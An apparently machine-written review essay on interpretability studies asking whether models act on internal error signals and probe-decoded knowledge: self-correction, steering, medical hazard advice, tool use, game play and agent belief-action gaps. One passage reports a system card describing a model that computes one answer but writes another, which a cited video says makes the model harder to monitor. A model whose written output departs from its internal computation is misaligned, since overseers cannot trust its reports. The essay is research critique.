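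The model may mostly repeat its first answer, which would explain both the low correction rate and the unchanged correct steps. The warning marks a step as suspect but doesn't supply the missing carry, and the model must redo the sum with the same weights. Sun and colleagues gave the warning as text and didn't edit the signal that the probe reads, so they didn't test whether the model uses that signal.

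## Does an internal sign of error make a model correct its own reasoning?

A model that reasons in writing reads its earlier steps before it produces each new one, so it has many chances to correct a mistake. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that models detect many of their mistakes internally but can't use what they detect. The researchers had nine models solve mathematics problems in numbered steps, then trained a linear probe on the model's internal state at the end of each solution to predict whether the final answer was wrong.

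On 200 new problems, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.95 in Qwen2.5-3B but only 0.74 in the 7B version. Stated confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, averaged 4.55 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for correct ones. In one solution, the 3B model calculated that a farmer's cows give 260 litres of milk a day, then multiplied by 30 instead of 7 to get the weekly total. It rated its confidence at 5, while the probe's estimated probability of an error was 0.93.

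Yuan and colleagues tried four ways of using the signal to raise accuracy. None helped much, and they conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal". The evidence for both claims is weaker than it looks.

### Wrong solutions or hard problems

The AUROC of 0.95 comes from one solution per problem, so it only compares solutions to different problems. A probe could do well by detecting which problems are hard for the model. Suppose a model solves an easy problem in four of five attempts and a hard one in one of five. A probe that gives every solution to the hard problem an error score of 0.8 and every solution to the easy one 0.2 has an AUROC of 0.80 over the ten solutions, although it can't tell a right solution from a wrong one on either problem.

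To check whether the probe was only detecting difficulty, Yuan and colleagues sampled five solutions to each of 50 problems. The 3B model's solutions to 18 of the problems were a mix of right and wrong. On those, the average error score was 0.48 for wrong solutions and 0.28 for correct ones, a gap of 0.55 standard deviations. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the AUROC is about 0.65. The gap was slightly larger in the 7B model and in Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.13 standard deviations in Qwen2.5-14B. The probe seems to pick up something besides difficulty, but far less than 0.95 suggests.

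One of the four attempts to use the signal supports the same conclusion. Yuan and colleagues sampled 12 solutions to each problem and kept the one with the lowest error score. The table shows the accuracy of this method.

| How the solution was chosen | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 56% | 72% |
| By the probe | 62% | 70% |
| By majority vote on the answer | 75% | 75% |
| By a perfect judge | 88% | 91% |

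A probe that ranked solutions to the same problem with an AUROC of 0.95 should have come much closer to the perfect judge. The gap is evidence against the signal as a reliable indicator of errors, but this test can't show whether the signal is causal because it never changes the model's internal states.

The difficulty of the problem could also explain why the signal appears so early. After only the first step of a solution, the probe had an AUROC of 0.79, while a classifier given the text of that step had 0.59. Yuan and colleagues take the difference as a measure of what the model conceals. But the model's state after the first step also carries information about the problem, which the text classifier was not given. On the same 89 solutions, the probe's AUROC was only slightly higher at the end (0.80), when the text already contained the mistakes.

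### Subtracting a warning

To steer the models, Yuan and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the state's component along the probe's error direction. A multiple of 1 removes the component, as ablation does, and larger multiples reverse it. With the five multiples they tried, accuracy rose by at most 4 points and fell by as much as 6.

Yuan and colleagues only weakened or reversed the internal signal of error, and they measured final accuracy. This tests whether removing the signal makes the reasoning correct, and there is little reason to expect that it would. If the signal leads the model to recheck its steps, removing it should make corrections rarer. The obvious experiment is to strengthen the signal during a wrong solution and count how often the model goes back. Final accuracy would not show that a model went back if it then failed to find the mistake.

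Their patching experiment is no more informative. They blended states from a correct solution into a new attempt at the same problem, and an equal blend cut the 3B model's accuracy from 65% to zero. A state encodes the next word, among other things, and two solutions rarely use the same words in the same places, so averaging their states would probably wreck the text whether or not the error signal mattered.

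One edit in that experiment, subtracting the error direction, did seem to work, raising the 7B model's accuracy from 33% to 47%. But all the figures for this model are close to multiples of one-fifteenth, so the test may have had only 15 runs, in which case the gain would be two extra correct answers. Yuan and colleagues also report no comparison with random directions. The result is too weak to show that the signal is causal, but it hardly supports their claim that it isn't.

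In the last attempt, the researchers asked the models to review their solutions and correct any errors. Doing this for every problem lowered accuracy by 3 points. Doing it only after wrong answers, as a perfect error detector would allow, raised accuracy by 1 point, so the 3B model corrected about one in 40 of its wrong answers. These models are evidently poor at correcting their work on request, which would limit the benefit of any error signal, even one that the model uses.

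Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, ran a better-controlled steering test. They took solutions that Gemma-2-9B had got right, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The model then ignored the error, corrected it explicitly or followed it to a wrong answer. It followed 3.9% of the errors in grade-school arithmetic, but 40.9% of those in BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

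Probes predicted whether the model would follow the error with 86.2% accuracy, though some of that accuracy could come from identifying the task. Steering along a single probe direction changed the outcome in none of the 726 cases where the model had ignored the error and in at most 5% of those where it had followed it. Steering along random directions had equally little effect. Steering along eight directions at once, at the highest strength, changed the outcome in 14 of 57 cases where the model had followed the error (24.6%, 95% interval 15% to 37%). The model explicitly corrected the error in too few cases to tell whether steering affects correction.

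Jia and Mu fitted their directions to predict what the model did next, but testing an error signal requires a direction that tracks whether the step is wrong. Their result is good evidence that a direction can predict a model's behaviour accurately and still be a poor way to change it.

### The same error in the user's message

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) found that models correct many more errors in the user's message than in their own reply, even when the text is the same. In the simplest case, the user asks what 1 + 1 is, and "The answer is 3" appears either at the end of the user's message or at the start of the model's reply. Llama-3.1-8B corrects the error when it is in the user's message, but when it is in the model's own reply, the model ends its turn without correcting it.

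Tsui tested 14 open models without reasoning training and defined the *blind spot* as

$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy with the error in the model's reply}}{\text{accuracy with the error in the user's message}}.$$

On grade-school problems with a planted mistake, the average accuracies were 18.3% and 88.1%, a blind spot of about 79%. The average blind spot across all models and datasets was 64.5%. The models could therefore work out the right answer in most cases where they left their own apparent error uncorrected.

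To find out what makes the difference, Tsui recorded the residual stream at the last token of the error. Tsui's *conversational-role direction* is the average state for errors in the reply minus the average for errors in the user's message. Subtracting this direction at layer 13, at that token only, made the models correct more of the errors in their own replies. The table gives accuracy on the grade-school problems.

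| Steering strength | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama, random vector | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen, random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9% | – | 19.0% | – |
| 1 | 3.4% | 1.8% | 25.6% | 22.6% |
| 3 | 25.8% | 1.9% | 31.4% | 19.1% |
| 5 | 31.4% | 2.8% | 60.8% | 19.2% |
| None, error in the user's message | 65.2% | – | 89.5% | – |

Steering the opposite way at a strength of 3 reduced Llama's corrections to zero. The direction is the same for every problem, and it worked on harder problems that Tsui had not used to compute it, so it can't contain the right answers or the locations of the mistakes. The model has to get those from the text. This suggests that the model has what it needs to correct the error, and that a separate signal about whose turn it is affects whether it does so.

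The experiment doesn't show whether the text's role affects error detection or only what the model does after detecting an error. A model might detect the error in both the user's message and its own turn but act on it only in the user's message, which would be the gap between detection and action that Yuan and colleagues describe. Or it might check text for errors only when replying to someone else, so its own turn would contain no error signal to act on. Training an error probe on identical text in both roles, and reading it again during steering, would help distinguish these explanations.

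Another possible explanation is that the steering works partly by making the model keep writing. When the error is in the user's message, the model has to write a reply, whereas after an error in its own turn it can stop. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of the role from the effect of the turn's position.

If Tsui used the raw mean difference, as the formula implies, an edit of strength 1 equals the natural difference between the two roles. An edit of that size closed only about 2% of the gap in Llama and 9% in Qwen, where a random vector closed 5%. The larger effects needed edits three to five times as large. In Che and Li's terms, this is control with little sign of sufficiency, although editing one token at one layer may miss much of what the role signal does. At a strength of 5, Llama sometimes wrote the marker that opens the assistant's turn before correcting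 the error, as if its own text were a message from the user.

### Two routes to correction

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, more than steering did. Tsui found that the word moved the state along the role direction by less than a tenth of the natural difference in both models. "Wait" must therefore work mostly in some other way, perhaps because a correction often follows that word in the training data.

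Training can also remove most of the blind spot. Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces that included corrections. On the grade-school problems, the model's accuracy after errors in its own reply rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. Most of the traces were not about mathematics, so the model probably learned a habit of correcting itself rather than new arithmetic. Models trained to reason at length show little or no blind spot.

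All these figures are for planted errors. When Tsui moved mistakes that models had made themselves into the user's message, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, and some of those corrections may just reflect a second attempt at the problem. So models usually leave natural mistakes uncorrected mainly because they don't recognise the mistake or can't solve the problem, rather than because of the role it appears in.

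One reason planted errors are easier to catch may be that they don't match the model's earlier internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey put an out-of-place word into a model's reply, and the model usually said, correctly, that it hadn't meant to write it. When Lindsey also added a vector for the word's concept to the model's states at earlier tokens, the model claimed the word was intentional. The test used 50 random pairs of sentences and words, with vectors for unrelated concepts as a control. In Claude Opus 4.1, adding the vector after the word did not make the model apologize for it less often.

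This is causal evidence that the model's judgment of its own output depends on states that precede the output. A model could make this judgment by estimating how likely it was to write that word in that place. Such a check would flag text that someone else had inserted, but it would miss most of the model's own mistakes, because the model was likely to write them.

### Returning to the topic under steering

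Models sometimes correct themselves unprompted when activation steering takes them off topic. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain things such as how to calculate a probability, while steering them with an SAE latent for an unrelated subject. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B began to write about standing, sitting and lying positions, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to probability, even though the steering continued.

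Self-correction is rare. Llama-3.3-70B started again in 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses, and the later attempt was better than the first in 3.8%. In four smaller models, the rate of successful recovery stayed below 1%. Without steering, McKenzie and colleagues saw no restarts in 7,892 responses.

They then looked for latents that help produce the restarts. They paired each question with either its own answer or the answer to another question, and found 26 latents whose activity differed between the two. Setting these to zero during steering cut the restart rate from 7.4% to 5.5%. With nearly 4,900 responses in each condition, chance is unlikely to explain the drop. Ablating random latents that were similarly active did not reduce successful recoveries, and the effect held on 20 new questions. The 26 latents therefore contribute to restarts, but about three quarters of the restarts still occurred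 without them. Only about half of the latents were more active on mismatched answers, so the set is not simply a detector of off-topic text.

Reading off-topic text is enough to make a model restart its answer, even without steering. McKenzie and colleagues started an unsteered model's replies with the openings of steered responses. The model restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% under steering in the matched comparison. About 95% of the unsteered model's corrections succeeded, compared with about half under steering. Restarting therefore doesn't require a special ability to sense that someone has edited the model's states.

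An internal signal could still be involved, since text affects the next word only by changing the model's states. The 26 latents may be part of how the off-topic text triggers a restart. Ablating them in the unsteered model while it processes that text would test this directly.

After a restart, something also seems to help the model stay on topic. The researchers compared the relevance of text written under continued steering from three starting points. It scored 8.7 with no prior text, 30.4 after ordinary on-topic text, and 54.5 in the model's own text after a correction. They conclude that recent on-topic text explains only about half of the improvement. But they define a recovery as an episode in which the later attempt scored higher than the first. If all 447 episodes in this comparison met that definition, the third score comes from episodes selected because the model improved, which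 would exaggerate the difference.

Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction made it restart more often under steering, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed the same. More restarts therefore don't necessarily mean better monitoring.

### Doubt inserted into the text

If models rarely register their own errors, supplying the doubt from outside should show whether they can act on it. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, had four models state their confidence after every step of a mathematical solution. The analysis used only problems that a model solved in some attempts and failed in others, so it is less prone than the probe of Yuan and colleagues to confuse errors with difficulty. Claude Opus 5.5 located the first wrong step in each of 2,017 flawed solutions.

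Stated confidence barely changed at that step. Its average ranged from 95.1% to 99.9% across models. It fell by 10 points or more in 8.7% of cases for Llama and in at most 1.6% for the other models. Among steps at the same position in a solution, stated confidence distinguished wrong from sound reasoning with an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.56.

Theron then cut the solutions off after the wrong step, replaced the confidence tags with either 95% or 10%, and let the models continue. As a control, Theron did the same after correct steps. The table shows how often the final answer was right.

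| Model | After an error, 95% tag | After an error, 10% tag | After a correct step, 95% tag | After a correct step, 10% tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 27.5% | 92.6% | 89.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6% | 20.8% | 81.8% | 68.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.7% | 8.4% | 69.7% | 62.1% |
| Phi-4 | 2.0% | 24.5% | 93.8% | 75.7% |

The low tag raised the correction rate by 3.7 to 22.5 points. It contains no information about what went wrong, and both tags have the same format, so the models were responding to the expressed doubt. Doubt written in the text can therefore lead to a correction.

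The low tag raised Llama's accuracy by 10.2 points after an error but lowered it by 13.0 points after a correct step (right half of the table). A monitor that inserted the tag would therefore raise Llama's accuracy only if more than 13.0/(10.2 + 13.0), or 56%, of the steps it flagged were wrong.

Theron also told the models to re-examine their work whenever their confidence was below 50%. With the low tag, Llama went back over its steps in 92.3% of continuations after an error and 91.7% after a correct step, so the low tag made it reconsider about equally often whether or not it had made an error. With the 95% tag and the same instruction, it went back in 49.1% of continuations after an error and at most 4.5% after a correct step. Llama therefore responds to something about its errors when the low tag doesn't mask the difference, though it could be responding to problems that a wrong step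 causes later in the solution rather than to the step itself.

Theron edited the text but did not measure internal states, so the models may have had an internal error signal that didn't affect their stated confidence. Applying a probe at the first wrong step in the same problems would show whether that signal existed and whether it was stronger when the models later corrected the error.

A model can also reconsider repeatedly without settling on the answer it has worked out. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 calls this "answer thrashing" and discusses emotion-related features that are active during it. According to Papirus, in *Claude Opus 4.6 is Smarter — and Harder to Monitor*, a video about the card, the model computes one answer but writes another while features for panic, frustration and anxiety are active. The video describes no intervention on these features, so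 they may help to drive the behaviour or merely accompany it. Testing this would require suppressing them during an episode.

### A model trained to check every attempt

*The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* gives the clearest case of an internal check that determines what a model does next. It studies a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained by reinforcement learning to solve a number puzzle and check its work. For instance, the model might have to combine 20, 14 and 40 to make 28. It tries one combination after another and marks each as "this works" or "not 28".

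When the model reached a correct solution, 33 attention heads attended strongly to the target number. Switching off all 33, or just three of them, made the model reject correct solutions and keep searching in nearly all of 300 test cases. It also sharply reduced the activity of later neurons that promote words such as "success". These heads compare numbers in the text, much as the consistency heads compare digits in arithmetic, but here the comparison controls whether the model stops or tries again.

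Removing the check changed the model's ordinary behaviour, which is evidence that the model uses it. The finding also fits the idea of a gate, since training had made the model act on the result of a check after every attempt. In the version without this training, which was given five examples of the format, the three heads had a smaller effect, but switching off all the heads that attended to the target still prevented most verifications.

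Checking was harder to disable in a larger reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. When the researchers switched off 351 of its 1,920 attention heads, it at first rejected correct solutions but then usually recovered, writing for example "Wait, 68 - 11 + 5 is 62 so that works." Some other part of the network could evidently still compare the result with the target. The prompt gave both models the target, so neither was tested on judging its reasoning without knowing what the result should be.

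## Can the gap between what a model represents and what it does be measured?

To measure the knowledge-action gap, researchers subtract the score of the model's behaviour from the score of a probe:

$$G = M(\text{probe}) - M(\text{behaviour}),$$

where $M$ is some measure of performance. The subtraction only makes sense if $M$ is the same measure in both terms, applied to the same cases and labels. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, report a gap of 53 percentage points in a medical task, and their study is a good illustration of how much such a figure depends on these choices.

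Qwen 2.5 7B wrote free-form advice in response to 400 short descriptions of patients. Three physicians judged that 144 of the descriptions contained a hazard, such as a drug interaction or an obstetric emergency, and that 256 were benign. A keyword search counted the advice as detecting a hazard if it contained a phrase such as "call 911" or "call your doctor". By this rule, the model detected 65 of the 144 hazards (45.1%) and raised false alarms on 40 of the 256 benign cases.

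A linear probe did far better. Using the model's layer 23 states, averaged over all input tokens, it separated hazardous from benign cases with an AUROC of 0.982. Basu and colleagues subtract 45.1% from 98.2% to get their 53-point gap.

### Two different scales

AUROC measures how well the probe ranks hazardous cases above safe ones and doesn't depend on a threshold, so an AUROC of 0.982 doesn't mean that the probe detects 98.2% of hazards. The 45.1% is a detection rate at one threshold, and it ignores false alarms. If the gap is calculated by subtracting the detection rate from the AUROC, a model that told every patient to call 911 would have a gap of −1.8 points, even though its advice wouldn't distinguish patients in danger from those who weren't.

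A yes-or-no output also has an AUROC, if ties count as half. With a single threshold it equals the average of the sensitivity (the share of hazards detected) and the specificity (the share of benign cases correctly left alone):

$$\frac{0.451 + 0.844}{2} = 0.648.$$

The keyword search also missed advice in the third person, such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". When Basu and colleagues refined the search, the model's measured sensitivity rose to 72.9%, which cuts their measure of the gap by more than half.

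| Comparison | Probe | Output | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe AUROC, output sensitivity (as reported) | 0.982 | 0.451 | 0.531 |
| The same, with the refined keyword search | 0.982 | 0.729 | 0.253 |
| AUROC for both | 0.982 | 0.648 | 0.334 |
| Accuracy for both | 0.963 | 0.703 | 0.260 |

The last two rows are calculated from the study's published counts and use the original keyword search. Their figures are at least comparable with each other, but the 0.648 probably understates the output's performance, because it treats each reply as only yes or no, while the probe gives a graded score.

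The model's logits can also supply a graded score for the output. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a model that always answered "yes" when asked whether a conclusion was valid, so its answers had an AUROC of 0.5. A probe at layer 18 reached 0.96. But the difference between the model's logits for "yes" and "no" ranked the conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887, and moving the threshold made 81% of its answers correct. The gap between the probe and the output is 0.46 if we measure the answers and about 0.07 if we measure the logits. The output doesn't always come this close to the probe. On a test of grammar in a 14-billion-parameter model, *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) reports 1.000 for a probe but 0.792 for both the model's behaviour and a readout through its final matrix, so where information is lost seems to differ between tasks.

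### What the probe could have read

The hazardous and benign cases came mostly from different sources. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 benign ones were real messages from patients on Medicaid, a US public insurance programme. A classifier that labelled every physician-written case hazardous and every patient message benign would have a sensitivity of 132/144 and a specificity of 188/256. Its AUROC would be about 0.83 and its accuracy 80%, ten percentage points higher than Qwen's. Basu and colleagues report neither this baseline nor the probe's AUROC within each source, in the paper or its appendix.

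Still, the source of the cases can't explain all of the probe's success. An AUROC of 0.982 means the probe put fewer than 700 of the 144 × 256 = 36,864 pairs of a hazardous and a benign case in the wrong order. Physicians wrote both cases in 132 × 68 = 8,976 of those pairs. Even if every mistake fell in that group, the probe would have ranked about 92% of it correctly. This bound is much weaker for the real messages, which contain only 12 hazards and 2,256 pairs. The AUROC there could be as low as about 0.7, and these are the cases that most resemble actual use.

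A more serious possibility is that the probe mostly detected vocabulary. At layer 0, the earliest layer Basu and colleagues probed, it already had an AUROC of 0.964 and an accuracy of 95.5%. At layer 23 its accuracy was 96.25%, which is three more cases classified correctly. Averaging the states of all the tokens at such an early layer preserves little beyond which words the text contains. If those words are enough to identify the hazards, the gap is between the text and the model's advice, and the probe's accuracy is little evidence of what the model had computed. A classifier trained on word counts would test this, but the study doesn't include one.

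The probe also learned from the labels what the physicians counted as a hazard. Their list included 21 cases about privacy and 16 about taking prescriptions as directed. The model was told only to look for "any clinical hazard requiring action", and the keywords were mostly phrases about emergencies and contacting a doctor. Some of the model's misses may therefore reflect different definitions of a hazard.

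### Four attempts to correct the misses

Basu and colleagues tried four kinds of intervention. They tested the first on Steerling-8B, whose computation passes through a layer of 33,732 labelled medical concepts that an experimenter can set by hand, and the other three on Qwen. They call one of the interventions activation patching, but it is steering, because it adds a direction to the model's activations.

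| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling, hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling, random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen, hazard-related SAE latents raised | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, steering at layer 22, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Qwen, steering at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
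| Qwen, steering at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, steering at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The Steerling results look like noise. The best fixed-value edit set the hazard concepts to zero, which ought to make hazards harder to detect. Setting random concepts to zero changed the outcome in 55 of 132 cases, even though those concepts are almost always near zero already. The baseline replies were sampled at random, and rerunning an inconsistent model without any edits would probably give similar results. Steerling's baseline replies had a single-threshold AUROC of only 0.52, so it was hardly detecting hazards before the edits.

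The null result for the SAE is weak. The SAE was trained on only 62,662 tokens, and an average of 1,455 of its 16,384 latents were active on each token, which is hardly sparse. Basu and colleagues edited 20 latents. Editing random latents also changed nothing, so we have no evidence that this kind of edit could have altered any reply.

Steering at layer 23 worked best. At strength 1 it did no better than a random direction, which corrected seven misses and lost seven detections. At strength 10 it corrected 19 and lost four. There was no random control at that strength, but at strength 5 a random direction corrected three and lost nine, while steering had a net gain of ten. So the direction seems to control the advice to some extent.

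It is less clear what that direction represents. Both steering directions were the difference between the model's average state for hazards it had detected and its average state for hazards it had missed. The original keyword search determined which hazards counted as detected, so some corrections may only have changed the wording, from "contact the patient's provider" to "call your doctor". A general push towards urgent advice would also correct misses while losing few detections, and Basu and colleagues don't report how often steering caused false alarms on benign cases. The layer 23 direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.50 with the direction from benign to hazardous cases. None of the interventions moved Qwen along the direction the probe had read.

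### One measure for the probe and the output

Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026) avoided the mismatch of scales in *Decodable but Not Actionable*. They gave eight models text descriptions of engineering sketches and asked how two elements were related, for example whether two lines were parallel. There were eight possible answers. They tested the probes and the models on the same 2,000 new pairs and scored both by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the eight answers. The probes scored 0.683 to 0.725 and the models 0.028 to 0.344. The gap between a model and its probe ranged from 0.381 to 0.686.

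Part of this gap came from the models' preference for certain labels. Mistral-7B, for example, answered "Coincident" 99.8% of the time. Correcting for each model's favourite labels reduced the largest gap from 0.686 to 0.562 and the smallest from 0.381 to 0.345.

The controls also show that a probe's score means little without a baseline. Probes on untrained models with random weights scored 0.475 to 0.546, while uniform guessing would score 0.125. Training the models added only about 0.2. A flexible classifier given the raw numbers from the sketches, without a language model, scored about 0.70, as well as the probes on trained models. The relations were already in the input, and training made them easier for a linear probe to read.

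Liang and colleagues then fine-tuned three models on 400 labelled pairs and trained new probes on the same pairs. The fine-tuned models scored 0.637 to 0.699 and the probes 0.611 to 0.627, so the gap reversed slightly. This suggests that much of the original gap came from comparing a trained probe with a model that hadn't been trained on the task. It doesn't show that the original models already represented the information but didn't use it, because fine-tuning can change a model's representations as well as its answers.

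*Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares the accuracy of a probe with the accuracy of the model's own answers. The task was to decide whether a user's request requires outside information, computation, or an action such as a booking. On 920 requests, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B got all three decisions right 94.0% of the time, while the model itself, with four examples in its prompt, did so 68.0% of the time. The 26-point gap is the difference between the 29.6% of requests where only the probe was right and the 3.6% where only the model was.

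The test set included topics and benchmarks the researchers had kept out of training. Even so, classifiers that saw only the text of the request reached 83–86%, so most of the 26 points could be gained without access to the model's states. On 220 requests with misleading wording, such as a question about a "Current Stock" report that already contains the answer, the text classifiers fell to 36–39% and the probes to 58–62%. The probes evidently picked up something beyond vocabulary, but much less reliably than one would expect from the 94% figure. Choo and colleagues did not intervene on the states, and they say their experiments don't test whether the models use this information.

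It is also possible to measure knowledge without a probe. Floro and Benedetto (2026), in *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models*, asked models whom a festival should invite to speak on a cultural topic, such as Feng Shui, with two people and "either" as the options. Their score is the log-odds of "either":

$$S = \log \frac{P(\text{either})}{P(\text{first}) + P(\text{second})}.$$

They measured how far $S$ moved in the invitation prompt when one of the people belonged to the culture associated with the topic, compared with a prompt in which neither did. They measured the same shift for a direct question about which identity was most associated with the topic. In Mistral-7B the shift was 12.31 for the direct question and 3.45 for the invitation, and across eight models the ratio of the first to the second was between 3.3 and 6. Blocking attention from the associated identity to the topic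 in two or three heads reduced the invitation shift by 9% to 23%, while blocking it in random heads in the same layers did not, so the association has a causal effect on the decision. But calling the ratio a gap assumes that the association *should* decide who gets the invitation. A model could represent where Feng Shui comes from and still reasonably answer that either speaker would be suitable.

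### What acting on the probe would achieve

Another approach is to let the probe make the decision and compare the results. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) did this for the decision to use a calculator or a search engine. They defined a tool as necessary if the model got a question wrong at least once in ten attempts without it. The models' decisions disagreed with this standard on 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic questions.

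The researchers split each mismatch between a model's need for a tool and its use of one into two steps, from the actual need to the probe's prediction and from that prediction to the model's action. In the two models they traced, most of the errors came from the second step. They then forced the model to call the tool when the probe predicted a need and prevented the call otherwise. On new arithmetic questions, the rate of wrong decisions fell from 41.6% to 9.4% for Qwen3-8B and from 37.8% to 14.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

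Qwen needed the calculator on only about 14% of the arithmetic questions, so never calling it would have been wrong about 14% of the time. Most of Qwen's improvement therefore required no information about the question. Llama needed the calculator on about 41%, so neither always calling it nor never calling it comes close to 14.8%, and the probe must have contributed information about when to call. Some of that information could come from the length of the sum, since Cheng and colleagues point out that an arithmetic problem's difficulty is visible in its text.

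Games make it possible to state the gap in points won. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, had models play repeated games with two moves, A and B, against an opponent who chose A with a fixed but unknown probability. A probe on the model's state just before each move estimated that probability. If $\hat b(a')$ is the decoded probability that the opponent plays $a'$, and $u(a,a')$ is the payoff from playing $a$ against it, the best response is

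$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_{a'} \hat b(a')\, u(a,a').$$

The gap is the expected payoff from $a^*$ minus the expected payoff from the model's own play, both against the opponent's true strategy. Suppose playing A yields 6 if the opponent plays A and 2 if the opponent plays B, while playing B yields 3 and 5. If the decoded probability that the opponent plays A is 0.7, the expected payoff is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8 for A and 3.6 for B, so $a^*$ is A. If the decoded probability is right, a model that chooses each move half the time averages 4.2, so its gap is 0.6.

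Responding to the decoded belief would have earned more than the models' own play in about 95% of 1,000 games. That percentage doesn't show how large the gain was, because a model leaves something to gain whenever it gives the worse move any probability. On a scale where random play is 0% and play with perfect knowledge of the opponent is 100%, Llama 3.1 70B reached 34.4%. Responding to the decoded belief would have closed 96.2% of the remaining gap, raising the score to about 97.5%.

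Most of this gap probably reflects a failure to compare the payoffs printed in the prompt, rather than a failure to act on the belief that the probe decoded. The researchers drew the payoffs at random between 0 and 10. If the draws were independent, then in half of all games one move pays more whatever the opponent does, as in the paper's example prompt. If the opponents' probabilities were also spread evenly between 0 and 1, a player who always assumed a fifty-fifty opponent would reach about 87% on the same scale. On those assumptions, the decoded belief accounts for only about 10 of the 63 points between Llama and the best response to that belief.

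Other results in the paper fit this reading. A linear classifier trained on the visible history estimated the opponent's strategy almost as well as the probe did, and that estimate takes little more than counting past moves. The models had a strong bias towards the letter A. When the researchers wrote the decoded belief into the prompt, the models' moves changed a lot but their payoffs did not consistently improve. Steering along the probe's direction brought the models' play closer to how they played against an opponent who really had the target strategy. This happened in only about 70% of trials, where chance is 50%, so the belief has some influence on the move. For GPT-5.4 mini, a newer model tested only through its outputs, the gap largely closed with two moves and reopened with three.

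### The gap before and after reasoning

A model can also act badly because it is unsure of the situation. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, separate the cost of uncertainty from the cost of acting against one's own estimate. Their agent, gpt-oss-20b, moves around a small grid in which it must collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. Probes estimate a distribution $\hat q(s)$ over possible states $s$, such as where the agent is and whether it has the key. A second model infers from the agent's choices how much it values each state. If $v(s,a)$ is the inferred value of the state to which action $a$ leads from $s$, the *belief-action gap* of a chosen action $a$ is

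$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{\hat q}[v(s,a')] - \mathbb{E}_{\hat q}[v(s,a)],$$

and the value of knowing the state for certain is

$$I = \mathbb{E}_{\hat q}\big[\max_{a'} v(s,a')\big] - \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{\hat q}[v(s,a')].$$

$R$ and $I$ add up to the total expected loss, $\Delta = R + I$. Suppose the probe gives state 1 a probability of 0.6 and state 2 a probability of 0.4. Going left is worth 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, and going right is the reverse. An agent that knew the state would always get 1. If the agent doesn't know the state, its best action is to go left, which has an expected value of 0.6, so $I = 1 - 0.6 = 0.4$. If it goes right instead, the expected value is 0.4, so $R = 0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$ and the total loss is 0.6.

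Okcu and colleagues computed these quantities twice for each of 3,194 decisions, once for the action the model was forced to choose before reasoning and once for the action it chose afterward. Of these decisions, 762 involved states that were not in the probes' training data.

| Quantity | All decisions, before | All decisions, after | New states, before | New states, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
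| Total loss $\Delta$ | 0.681 | 0.582 | 0.700 | 0.670 |
| Belief-action gap $R$ | 0.467 | 0.268 | 0.316 | 0.199 |
| Value of knowing the state $I$ | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.384 | 0.472 |
| Entropy of the decoded belief | 1.494 | 2.085 | 2.788 | 3.020 |

After reasoning, the gap was smaller and the decoded belief was less certain. The researchers conclude that reasoning makes actions more consistent with beliefs without making the beliefs more certain. The results fit that explanation, but a less precise probe would also reduce $R$. In the two-state example, if the probe gives each state a probability of 0.5, both actions are worth 0.5 and $R$ is zero whichever action the agent takes. The probe did become less precise, since its accuracy at identifying the agent's exact location in new states fell from 34.8% to 13.1%.

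The inferred values are another weak point. Before reasoning, the value model predicted 29.2% of the agent's actions in new states, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four actions. After reasoning, it predicted 45.2%. A value model that explains the agent's choices better will make them look more consistent, so $R$ could fall for that reason alone. The study also fitted separate value models before and after reasoning, so the scale of the values may differ between them. The ratio $R/\Delta$ corrects for scale, and it also falls, from 69% to 46% over all decisions.

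Okcu and colleagues interrupted the agent's reasoning at many points and forced it to choose an action, to see when it settled on one. The probability of the action it eventually took rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter, and the preferred action typically stopped changing about halfway through. Changes in the preferred action rarely followed corrected beliefs. The correctness of the agent's answers to questions about its surroundings changed in only 14 of 682 such changes. In three decisions, the agent correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and then walked into it.

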